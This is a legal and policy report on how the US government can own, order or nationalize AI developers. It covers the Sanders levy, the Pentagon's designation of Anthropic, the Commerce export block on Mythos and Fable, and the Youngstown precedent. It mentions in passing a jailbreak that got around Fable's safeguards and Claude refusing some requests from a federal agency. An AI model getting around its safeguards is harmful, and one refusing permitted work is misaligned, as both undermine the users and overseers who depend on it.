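The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 allows a federal agency to "establish or acquire a corporation to act as an agency" only if a law specifically authorizes it. Congress passed the act partly because agencies had been creating companies under state law without its approval. A passive 5% stake in OpenAI would probably not need such authorization, since OpenAI would not be acting as a government agency. A stake large enough to direct the company would be harder to defend without a new law, which the Sanders bill would provide.

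Even a small donated stake faces other legal obstacles. American Action Forum's *AI: Brought to You by the Feds?* argues that Congress would have to create the fund, choose an agency to hold the shares, and decide how to use the proceeds. An existing statute lets the Treasury accept gifts of stock, but only if it sells the stock to reduce the national debt. The administration could not pay citizens dividends from the shares without an appropriation from Congress. The 2025 law that created Trump accounts restricted them to low-cost index funds, so OpenAI could not put its shares in the accounts.

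The administration has acquired many stakes in companies without a specific vote in Congress, usually through an existing grant, loan or defense program. If Trump accepted OpenAI's shares without a new law, it is hard to see who could sue, since OpenAI would have agreed and courts rarely let people sue just because they pay federal taxes. Congress could investigate or withhold money, and DeHaven expects Democrats to examine the stakes closely in 2027.

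### Whether a levy in stock is a tax

The Sanders bill labels its levy an excise, a tax on an activity or transaction. The label matters because the Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax, other than an income tax, among the states by population. That rule would make a direct tax on AI stock unworkable. For example, taxpayers in West Virginia, which has about 0.5% of the country's people, would have to supply about $35 billion of a $7 trillion tax, even though very few of them own an AI company.

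In *Flint v. Stone Tracy Co.* (1911), the Supreme Court upheld a tax on corporate income as an excise on the privilege of doing business as a corporation. Sanders could argue that his levy is likewise a tax on doing AI business. But the 1911 tax was 1% of net income above $5,000, so a company paid more when it earned more. Under the Sanders bill, a company with $201 million of AI sales and one with $50 billion would each owe half of their stock. The amount therefore depends much more on the company's ownership than on its business activity, which makes the levy look like a tax on property.

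The Supreme Court has not settled how far Congress can tax wealth. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), it upheld a tax on American stockholders' share of foreign companies' undistributed profits, but said its ruling did not address taxes on holdings, wealth or net worth.

A tax is not normally a taking of property, so the government owes no compensation for it. Opponents would argue that this levy is in substance a taking. They could cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which raisin growers challenged an order to set aside part of their crop for the government, 47% in one year. The Supreme Court held that this was a taking, even though the growers might get some of the proceeds. But the government had not presented the raisin order as a tax, and courts have almost never treated a genuine federal tax as confiscation.

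The bill's defenders have a respectable case, but a court skeptical of wealth taxes would have several grounds for rejecting it. The bill's emphasis on board seats may weaken their case, because Congress may use taxes to influence behavior but has rarely, if ever, used one to choose a company's directors.

A company would probably have to pay the tax before suing, because the Anti-Injunction Act generally bars lawsuits to stop the collection of a federal tax. The government's directors would therefore already be on the company's board while it sued the government.

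### When a company becomes part of the government

The Constitution's protection of free speech restricts the government, not private companies. A developer can therefore ban a customer for political reasons, or refuse to let its model write campaign material for one party, unless another law forbids it. If the government controlled the company, the Constitution could restrict these decisions too.

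The main case is *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995). Michael Lebron, an artist, rented a huge billboard in New York's Pennsylvania Station for a display attacking the Coors brewing family's politics. Amtrak, the passenger railroad, refused to show it. The law that created Amtrak declared that it was not a government agency, but the Supreme Court held that this could not free it from the First Amendment. Under the ruling, a corporation is part of the government for First Amendment purposes if the government created it by special law to further governmental objectives and kept permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors, as it had with Amtrak, where the president appointed six of the nine.

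A passive 5% stake falls far short of this test. The Sanders plan comes closer, because the holding would be permanent and would serve public goals. But private founders created OpenAI and Anthropic, and the commission would probably not appoint a majority of either board, though it might if an underpayment raised the holding to 60%. Permanence was decisive in 2017, when a federal appeals court considered the mortgage company Fannie Mae. A federal agency had run the company since 2008, but the court held that it was not part of the government because that control was not meant to be permanent.

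If courts did treat a developer as part of the government, it could not punish users for their opinions, and it would face constitutional limits on searching their conversations for the police. It would also have trouble refusing lawful but hateful requests, which developers now do routinely. Even if the government held only a small stake, it could still be responsible when officials pressured a company to suppress particular views, because courts can treat a private decision as the government's own if officials coerced it.

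### Two precedents: Intel and AIG

Trump has cited Intel as a model. In August 2025 he called for the chipmaker's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign. The two men met within days, Trump suggested that Intel give the government 10%, and Tan agreed. The government converted $8.9 billion of funding it had awarded but not yet paid into 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump seriously considering US equity stake in Nvidia, report says*. That works out to about $20.50 a share.

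The stake is passive. The government has no board seat, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. By July 2026 the stock had risen nearly 400%, according to Axios, so the holding was worth more than $40 billion. Chip stocks in general had also risen sharply, so the return doesn't show that government ownership helped Intel. The government can still have influence without formal power, since Tan gave up a tenth of the company to an administration that had just demanded his dismissal.

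The government's stake in the insurer AIG is a better example of one that brought control. On September 16, 2008, when AIG was about to run out of cash, the Federal Reserve offered to lend it up to $85 billion in return for interest and 79.9% of the company. AIG's directors accepted that evening. The government replaced the chief executive and put its votes in a trust with three trustees. By the end of 2012 it had sold all its shares and made a total profit of about $23 billion on the rescue.

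Starr International, a large AIG stockholder led by AIG's former chief executive Maurice Greenberg, sued for at least $25 billion. In *Starr International Co. v. United States* (2015), Judge Thomas Wheeler of the Court of Federal Claims ruled that the equity demand was illegal because the Federal Reserve could lend in an emergency and charge interest, but no law allowed it to take ownership as a condition of the loan. Wheeler still awarded Starr nothing, because without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and its stock would have been worthless.

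Both sides appealed. In 2017 the appeals court threw out the finding of illegality without deciding whether it was right. It held that Starr had no standing because the loss from issuing new stock fell on AIG itself. Only AIG could sue over that loss, and its board had decided in 2013 not to. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

This history makes a negotiated stake very hard to challenge. An OpenAI investor who objected to a 5% donation would face the same problem as Starr, because the company itself would be giving up the stock. The investor might instead sue the directors in Delaware for making the gift, but the directors could argue that it served the company's mission or its relations with the federal government.

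Wheeler awarded nothing because AIG had no future without the government's help. OpenAI and Anthropic are worth hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars without such help, so a court that found a demand for their shares illegal could hardly value the loss at zero.

### A regulator that profits

DeHaven compares the government to a referee with a financial interest in one of the teams. Axios raises the more specific problem that a government with a stake in OpenAI would have a financial interest in its own decisions about whether to limit the release of the company's models.

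That interest depends greatly on the size of the stake. Suppose a safety delay reduced OpenAI's value by 1%, or about $8.5 billion. A government with 5% would lose around $430 million on paper, which is tiny compared with a federal budget of about $7 trillion. Under the Sanders plan, a 10% fall in the value of AI companies would cost the fund $700 billion. A lasting fall of that size would reduce the yearly payments by about $35 billion, or $100 per person. Few politicians would want to explain that to voters, even if a sensible safety rule had caused the fall.

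Some of this conflict already exists. The economist Dean Baker, whose argument Avi-Yonah discusses, points out that the 21% corporate tax makes the government a kind of partner in every profitable company. A 5% stake would add 5% of the remaining 79%, raising the government's claim on each dollar of profit from 21 cents to about 25 cents. A 50% stake would raise it to about 60 cents. The comparison is incomplete because a stake in a single developer, unlike a tax that applies to all companies under the same rules, gives the government a reason to favor that developer over its rivals.

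Equal stakes in every developer would remove that favoritism but raise an antitrust problem. American Action Forum notes that federal antitrust law forbids one person to sit on the boards of two competitors, and fears that government directors with identical goals would coordinate the whole industry. The Sanders bill forbids the commission to use its votes to coordinate the conduct of competing companies. A strict reading of this rule might stop the commission from asking all the developers to delay a dangerous kind of model at the same time. Yet the ability to arrange a joint delay, which leaves no developer behind its rivals, is among the best reasons to want a common owner. Sanders has said that the public must be able to slow AI down, so his bill should probably allow coordination for safety.

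If a government wanted only a share of the profits, the separate fund that Kalash proposes would reduce the conflict, especially if the fund owned the same percentage of every developer and capped each holding. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which Sanders cites as a model, owns no more than 10% of any public company, according to TAG24. These measures would not address officials' private investments. Trump personally holds tens of millions of dollars of stock in Nvidia, another company in which he has considered a government stake, although the White House says outside institutions manage his investments.

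OpenAI's offer also shows that the problem can begin before the government owns any shares. In July the company was discussing a gift worth up to $43 billion with an administration that was deciding when OpenAI could release its models. Even if every official behaved honestly, OpenAI's competitors had reason to wonder whether they should offer something too.

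## Government orders to a private developer: Anthropic, the Pentagon and the Commerce Department

A government can also control a developer's decisions by giving it orders under a statute, without owning any of it. The Trump administration did this to Anthropic twice in 2026. The Pentagon tried to make the company drop two limits on how the military could use its Claude models, and excluded it from defense work when it refused. Three months later the Commerce Department issued an order that took Anthropic's two most capable models off the market for more than two weeks.

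### The contract dispute

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War) signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the military could use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations. It could not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. Both limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, and could not alter or switch off a model after delivering it.

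That autumn the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to kill people without supervision. On surveillance, it argued that existing laws were written without AI's capabilities in mind, so a lawful use could still be dangerous. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

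The Pentagon held that a supplier should have no say over lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later said Anthropic had wanted the Pentagon to call the company in real time whenever it needed an exception. That would be a serious problem during an attack. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, the two limits would have restricted the military little in practice, and the dispute was mostly about who decides. But a later administration could want something different or read the law more loosely, and only a contract term would have protected Anthropic against that.

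On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. Section 101 lets the president issue a priority order, which requires a company to accept a contract needed for national defense and perform it before its other work. The section also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, for example by reserving part of a data center's computers for the military. Willfully disobeying such an order is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison.

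Section 705 gives the president a separate power to demand information. President Biden used it in an October 2023 executive order to make developers report their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office.

Hegseth could have made two different demands under section 101. The simpler was to supply the existing model without the two contract terms, which would have required no retraining. But the Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer will not meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy is such a term, since it has a usage policy for all its customers. The government could have replied that the Pentagon's version was special, and that the Act would be useless if suppliers could write their own exceptions into every sale.

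The more ambitious demand was for a new Claude, trained not to refuse certain requests. The same rules seem to favor Anthropic on this demand, because a company may reject an order for something it does not supply. The government could have answered that Anthropic already trained special models for national security customers, so custom training was arguably a service it supplied. It could also have cited Trump's March 2020 order that General Motors accept contracts for ventilators, which the company had never sold. But General Motors was already preparing to make them and had no reason to challenge the order in court. Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude would require a much broader reading of the Act than forcing it to deliver the existing model.

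Both powers lapse unless Congress renews them, unlike section 721, which covers reviews of foreign investment. The renewal in force in February was apparently due to expire on September 30, 2026, and it is unclear whether Congress has extended it since. If it has not, Hegseth could not carry out the same threat today.

### The designation

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency in a social media post to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Michael wrote the risk analysis on March 2, the next working day, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

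The Pentagon relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court in Washington that it did not receive one set of the Pentagon's reasons until ten days after it sued.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Title 41, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| The risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a system |
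| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| First ruling | Blocked the designation on March 26 | Refused to suspend the designation on April 8 |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, August 27 | Lawful by two votes to one, September 25 |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for its criticism | The government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
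| Due process | Anthropic should have had notice first | A chance to respond afterward was enough |

### Why the two courts disagreed

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that section 3252 is about covert attacks by hostile actors, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The Pentagon had claimed that the company might disable Claude during an operation. When Anthropic showed that it lacked the access to do this, the government argued instead that a future version might contain hidden changes. Lin answered that the same was true of many software suppliers, and that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it.

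Lin concluded that the real motive was to punish Anthropic for speaking out, which violated the First Amendment. Michael's analysis partly blamed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also thought the earlier threat to use the Defense Production Act contradicted the designation, because the threat implied that Claude was essential to national security. A government can need a product and still distrust whoever controls it, so this contradiction is much easier to explain than Michael's email of March 4.

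On due process, Lin accepted that a real emergency can justify acting before hearing objections, but she found that the government had not shown one. Advance notice would have let Anthropic correct the mistake about remote access. The government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic. Lin rejected the company's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She did not require the Pentagon to keep buying Claude.

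The D.C. Circuit took a very different view in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that section 4713 does not require a bad motive. He held that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design by training restrictions into it. The law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", he wrote, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Katsas did not dispute Lin's conclusions about the narrower statute.

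The two courts disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Katsas pointed out that the Pentagon had done business with Anthropic through years of the company's public advocacy and had turned against it only after Anthropic refused the contract term, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. He also thought the Pentagon had a legitimate need to act quickly and could make a "clean break" without first examining every system that used Claude.

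Katsas relied on evidence that Claude had refused some government requests and that Anthropic had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Lin's account makes both incidents look minor. The refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had raised the military operation in a remark to another contractor, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it.

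The government's better argument is that nobody can tell what a model will refuse to do by reading its weights, the numbers it consists of. NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) quotes Justice Department lawyers calling models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them like hardware. Tests before deployment help but cannot cover every situation in a war. But this is a good reason to be careful with any AI model, including those the Pentagon still buys from Anthropic's competitors.

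Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" follows words about sabotage and malice and so should cover only deceptive or subversive acts. Under the majority's reading, the government could designate any contractor whose restrictions it disliked. National Law Review gives the example of an ordinary software supplier that can cut off a customer for not paying. Seventeen former security officials warned that developers will now hesitate to build in safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

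On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not decided as of November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because, since 2018, it has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive. Those reversals give the prediction some support, but full rehearings are rare, and it is hard to judge the odds from three successes without knowing how many requests failed.

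For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defense work. Other agencies can still use Anthropic's models. Lin cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was deploying the company's Mythos model in April.

### Free speech and compelled changes to a model

Both courts considered whether the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. Neither had to decide whether the government could make Anthropic change Claude, because Hegseth never carried out that threat.

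The First Amendment generally forbids the government from making people express a message they reject. In *303 Creative LLC v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not require a web designer to create wedding websites for same-sex couples. Anthropic trains Claude on a written "constitution" that includes principles such as respect for privacy and political freedom. It could argue that an order to train Claude on different principles resembles an order to rewrite a book. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) would support this argument, because the Supreme Court treated a social media company's rules about which posts to display as expression, even though software applies them.

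The government could cite *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law cutting federal funding to universities that kept military recruiters off campus. The law regulated what universities did, and nobody would mistake a recruiter's message for the university's own. Similarly, few people would take a list of targets on a classified system for Anthropic's opinion. It is also uncertain whether a model's output counts as speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's words as protected speech.

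The answer may therefore depend on what change the government orders. An order to make a model better at recognizing tanks looks like regulation of a tool. If officials ordered a developer to make its model praise the president, they would almost certainly lose in court. An order to remove a model's refusal to help with surveillance falls between these, since Anthropic would describe the refusal as a moral position and the Pentagon would call it a defect in the product.

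An order to withhold a model raises a free-speech question too. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that requiring a license to export encryption code was an unlawful restraint on speech. The full court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules. A developer could revive the argument, but a model file containing billions of numbers is less obviously expression than code that programmers read and discuss.

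### The block on Mythos and Fable

Anthropic's Mythos 5 was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the company offered it only to selected partners. It offered the general public Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards. On June 12, 2026, three days after Fable's launch, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff.

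The department acted after a company reported a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards that supposedly gave users the abilities of Mythos. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies the company as Amazon, which owns a large non-voting stake in Anthropic. Anthropic replied that the method was simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses. According to Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic had not received detailed written support for the government's position.

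The order took the form of an "is-informed" letter, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Export rules normally list the products that need a license. In an "is-informed" letter, the department tells a single company that it needs a license for a particular product, and the requirement applies immediately. The department used these letters in 2022 to stop Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China. It had never before used them for AI models or for access to models that stay on a developer's own computers. The letter could cover foreigners inside the United States because export law treats releasing controlled technology to them as an export to their country.

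Americans could legally have kept using both models. But Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationalities in real time, according to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), so it shut off access for everyone. Customers could still use its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8. On June 26 the department let Anthropic restore Mythos to about 100 American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The department withdrew the order on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access for other customers the next day.

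In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on releases, including those of future models. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed these promises. The public still does not know how serious the jailbreak was or whether Anthropic fixed it, and so cannot tell how much harm the order prevented.

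Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The request is reasonable, but a process lasting several weeks would have been little use if anyone could already turn Fable into a hacking tool. Congress could allow an immediate block that expires unless the department gives written reasons within, say, five days and defends them before a judge within two weeks.

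### GPT-5.6 and voluntary review

In June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to a small group of government-approved partners, and OpenAI postponed the full launch. Sam Altman supported extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers". OpenAI had received no order and was legally free to refuse, but it had just seen the government take a competitor's best models off the market, which must have made refusing look risky.

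Trump's executive order of that month set up a more orderly process, a voluntary review up to 30 days before release. If Anthropic had submitted Fable, the government might have learned of the jailbreak before anyone depended on the model. The review could also have lasted longer than the 18-day block without interrupting customers' work. Developers can still decline the review, because a president normally cannot create new duties for private companies without a statute. The Commerce Department could then respond to the release with another letter.

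| Action in 2026 | How fast | Protection for the company | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain designation | Seven days after the ultimatum | 30 days to appeal, but only after it took effect | The Pentagon, a court or Congress |
| Export order on Mythos and Fable | Three days after Fable's launch | No public process and little court review | The Commerce Department, which withdrew it after 18 days |
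| Request to limit GPT-5.6 | Before the full launch | OpenAI could legally refuse | The White House or OpenAI |
| Voluntary review | Up to 30 days before release | The developer can decline | The president |

The government acted within days in both Anthropic cases, while the courts took much longer. Lin blocked the Pentagon's measures 27 days after Hegseth announced them, which is fast for a lawsuit, but the two main rulings took about six months. A block that took 27 days would probably have come too late to help with the export order, which lasted only 18 days. Congress has also exempted export decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which courts normally use to cancel unreasonable agency decisions, though Anthropic could still have brought a constitutional claim.

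The officials who gave these orders serve an elected president, so voters have some influence over them. The government can enforce the orders itself. It can cancel a contract, and a willful breach of export law can bring up to 20 years in prison.

### Orders without ownership

Neither order changed who runs Anthropic. Amodei remained chief executive, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust still elects most of the directors. The government has its own director at U.S. Steel, but it has none at Anthropic who could hear about the next model early. The government has to learn about a problem from outside the company, find a statute that covers the problem and issue a new order.

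The Commerce Department got promises about future models in less than three weeks, whereas the Pentagon's campaign failed to remove either of Anthropic's limits. The main reason is probably that the Commerce Department could take away more of Anthropic's business. Its export order closed the entire market for Anthropic's best models. Anthropic feared that the Pentagon's measures would cost it billions of dollars of revenue in 2026, but it had many other customers, and its valuation passed $900 billion while the designation was in force.

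Officials can also stop a company's work more easily than they can compel good work. They could quickly confirm that Fable was offline. If Hegseth had ordered a new Claude, he would have depended on unwilling researchers to train it, and the Justice Department's argument that models are too opaque to inspect would have applied to the new model too. The researchers could also have resigned, because section 101 of the Defense Production Act does not cover employment contracts.

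## Nationalization: the steel seizure of 1952 and the atomic energy monopoly

In its disputes with Anthropic, the government could stop some of the company's work but could not run the company. Nationalization would let the government run it, either by taking ownership or by taking all power to direct the business while the owners keep their shares. In 1952, President Truman took control of most American steel mills without asking Congress and without taking ownership, and the Supreme Court stopped him within two months. Congress had created a government monopoly over atomic energy in 1946, and part of it still exists.

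### Forecasts and proposals

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, forecast in "The Project," a chapter of his 2024 *Situational Awareness*, that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some kind of project to build AGI. The leading developers would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Aschenbrenner did not expect this to look like literal nationalization. The companies might work for the Pentagon under defense contracts, as Boeing does, or in a joint venture.

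Aschenbrenner makes this argument partly because he doubts that any private company can protect a model from a determined Chinese effort to steal it. He also argues that a chief executive or a nonprofit board should not control something comparable to a nuclear arsenal, and that a single project could use part of its lead to slow down for safety, which competing companies cannot easily do.

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of these forecasts, found that most of the technical ones were proving accurate as of May 2026, but the political ones were not, since no developers had merged and Congress had not appropriated the predicted trillions of dollars. The forecast still has up to two years to run.

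The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the public to own the AI companies now. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he objects to a draft law, backed by Anthropic, under which regulators would block a model only if it might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. Some readers thought the column called for a bailout. Ackerman replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the owners should get nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take the companies from them.

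Other proposals would have the government wait for a crash. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes turning failed developers into national laboratories under democratic control. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that any public rescue should end in public ownership, which most of the 2008 rescues did not. Waiting would cost much less, and the rescue of AIG suggests that owners of a failing company have little bargaining power. But the public would gain control only of companies that investors had given up on, and these may not be the ones with the most dangerous models.

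Some executives also take nationalization seriously. According to Futurism, Sam Altman said early in 2026 that he had long thought it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he considered this unlikely on the current path. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* reports that he also spoke of a close partnership with governments. Fortune (2026) quotes Alex Karp, who runs the defense software company Palantir, warning other executives that "we're going to be nationalized". Karp wants Silicon Valley to cooperate with the military, which is Palantir's customer, so the warning also suits his business.

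Samuel Hammond, an economist at the center-right think tank Foundation for American Innovation, distinguishes degrees of nationalization. In *What AI nationalization could really look like*, Ufberg reports that Hammond considers an outright purchase implausible because the companies are so expensive and the government would probably damage what it bought. Hammond sees a plausible case for a public fund that shares in the profits, but he thinks the government is much more likely to use contracts, export controls and security designations, which are cheaper and easier. Kalash counts such measures as nationalization and concludes that nationalization has already begun, but these measures leave the owners in charge of most decisions.

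### State power and lost staff

A government that owned the leading developers would control the most capable AI as well as the army, the police and the tax records. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare a US national project with today's light regulation. They rate the risk of misuse as high under light regulation but low under a national project, because fewer people would have access to dangerous models. They rate the risks of war and of a lasting authoritarian regime as medium under light regulation and high under a national project, and the risk of losing control of AI as high under both. They base these ratings on judgment rather than measurement, and they favor an international halt over either course.

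Aschenbrenner answers that the American military could already seize power if it wanted to, but laws, courts and officers who refuse illegal orders prevent it, and these safeguards have lasted far longer than any AI company's special governance. This is a fair reason to distrust a company's chief executive with the same power. However, officers' refusals matter because a coup needs thousands of people to cooperate. If AI systems did much of their work, a president would need far fewer people, so a successful national project could weaken this safeguard.

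Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, takes no position on whether to centralize AGI development but suggests ways to make a centralized project safer. Congress would create a board of technical experts, and the project would need the board's approval before training a new model or expanding a model's access. Staff would have a protected way to dissent and an emergency channel to the top of government. The proposal bases that channel on a 1959 system for urgent intelligence, which in its first year cut the time for a message to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

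Political interference is another danger. R Street Institute cites OECD reports that found politically motivated meddling in state-owned enterprises.

The government might also lose the people it needs. *A critique of the call for public AI* (2024) argues that the government cannot solve this simply by paying more, because the work is so different from work in industry. Pay is still a problem, since the main federal pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year. Aschenbrenner's project would make recruiting harder by adding constant monitoring, intrusive vetting and limits on researchers' freedom to leave.

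Even some critics of the companies doubt that ownership would be enough. Jacobin (2026) summarizes Cecilia Rikap's argument that owning a company is not the same as controlling it, and that an American scheme would fall into a "nationalist trap".

### Truman and the steel mills

In late 1951 the steelworkers' union and the steel companies could not agree on a new contract. Federal mediators and a wage board failed to settle the dispute, and the union called a strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9, 1952. American troops were fighting in Korea, and nearly all weapons required steel. A few hours before the strike, Truman ordered the commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the mills and keep them running.

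Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills on the government's behalf. He could set wages and working conditions, but the companies could keep paying dividends unless he directed otherwise. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning and again twelve days later, but Congress took no action.

The companies sued. A district court ruled for them on April 30, but an appeals court suspended that ruling the same day, so the government kept the mills. On June 2, after the government had held the mills for 55 days, the Supreme Court ruled six to three against Truman in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

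Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the Court starts from the rule that a president's power must come from an act of Congress or the Constitution. Two statutes let the president take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them. The government called the procedure in one, the Defense Production Act, "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". Congress had also rejected an amendment in 1947 that would have allowed seizures in labor disputes. Black held that the Constitution does not let the president, as commander in chief, take private property to keep factories open, which he called "a job for the Nation's lawmakers".

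The justices were less united than the vote suggests. Fisher, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube CO. v. Sawyer 343 U.S. 579 (1952)*, notes that only Black and William O. Douglas insisted on specific authority for a seizure. Justia's *Presidential Action in the Domain of Congress* says Justice Tom Clark, who voted against Truman, joined the dissenters in rejecting Black's central argument. A president facing a graver emergency might therefore have won some of the majority's votes.

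Courts now rely mostly on the separate opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential actions into three categories.

| What Congress has done | The president's power | An order to seize an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized the action | At its greatest | Lawful, if the government pays for what it takes |
| Neither granted nor denied the power | In a "zone of twilight", in the words that Open Casebook's *Youngstown v. Sawyer (1952)* quotes | Uncertain; depends on the emergency and on past practice |
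| Expressly or implicitly refused it | At its "lowest ebb" | Almost certainly unlawful |

According to the National Constitution Center, Jackson put Truman's order in the third category because Congress had considered granting such a power and declined. Jackson called his categories somewhat oversimplified, and much depends on how a court interprets Congress's silence. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), for example, the Court let the president suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran, partly because Congress had long accepted similar settlements.

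### Seizing an AI developer

Suppose a president, without a new law authorizing it, ordered the commerce secretary to take over Anthropic because its next model was too dangerous to leave in private hands. The government would argue that the order falls into the second category, since Congress has never voted on whether a president may seize an AI company. The Sanders bill is weak evidence of what Congress wants, because a bill that dies in committee is not a refusal like the vote of 1947.

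Anthropic would have the better argument for the third. Congress has written detailed rules on how the government may place priority orders, restrict exports, review foreign investment and acquire corporations. It also let the government's power to requisition property under the Defense Production Act expire in 1953. What remains of the act would be poorly suited to Ackerman's plan.

The other statute that Truman declined to use is still in force. Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 allows the president to order certain military supplies from a company. If the company refuses, the president can take immediate possession of its plant and run it, paying fair compensation. A seizure that met these conditions would belong in the first category. But the section was written for factories and mines, and it is doubtful that access to a model counts as an "article" or that a rented data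 center counts as Anthropic's plant. The section also lets the government take over only a company's plant, not the company itself.

*Youngstown* would not block a nationalization law passed by Congress, since Black wrote that Congress can authorize the taking of private property for public use. A law that named two companies might be challenged as a bill of attainder, a law that punishes particular people without a trial, and the Constitution bans these. But if the government paid full price for the companies, it would be hard to call the law a punishment.

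A quick seizure would help the government much more with an AI developer than it helped Truman with the steel mills. When Truman lost in court, the owners got their mills back in working order. If officials controlled Anthropic for 55 days, as long as Truman held the mills, they could copy Claude's weights within hours. A judge could order them to delete the copies, but nobody could easily confirm that they had.

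### What the owners would be owed

The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property "for public use, without just compensation". The public use requirement is easy to meet, and national defense would certainly qualify. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the Supreme Court let a city take people's homes for private redevelopment because the project served a public purpose.

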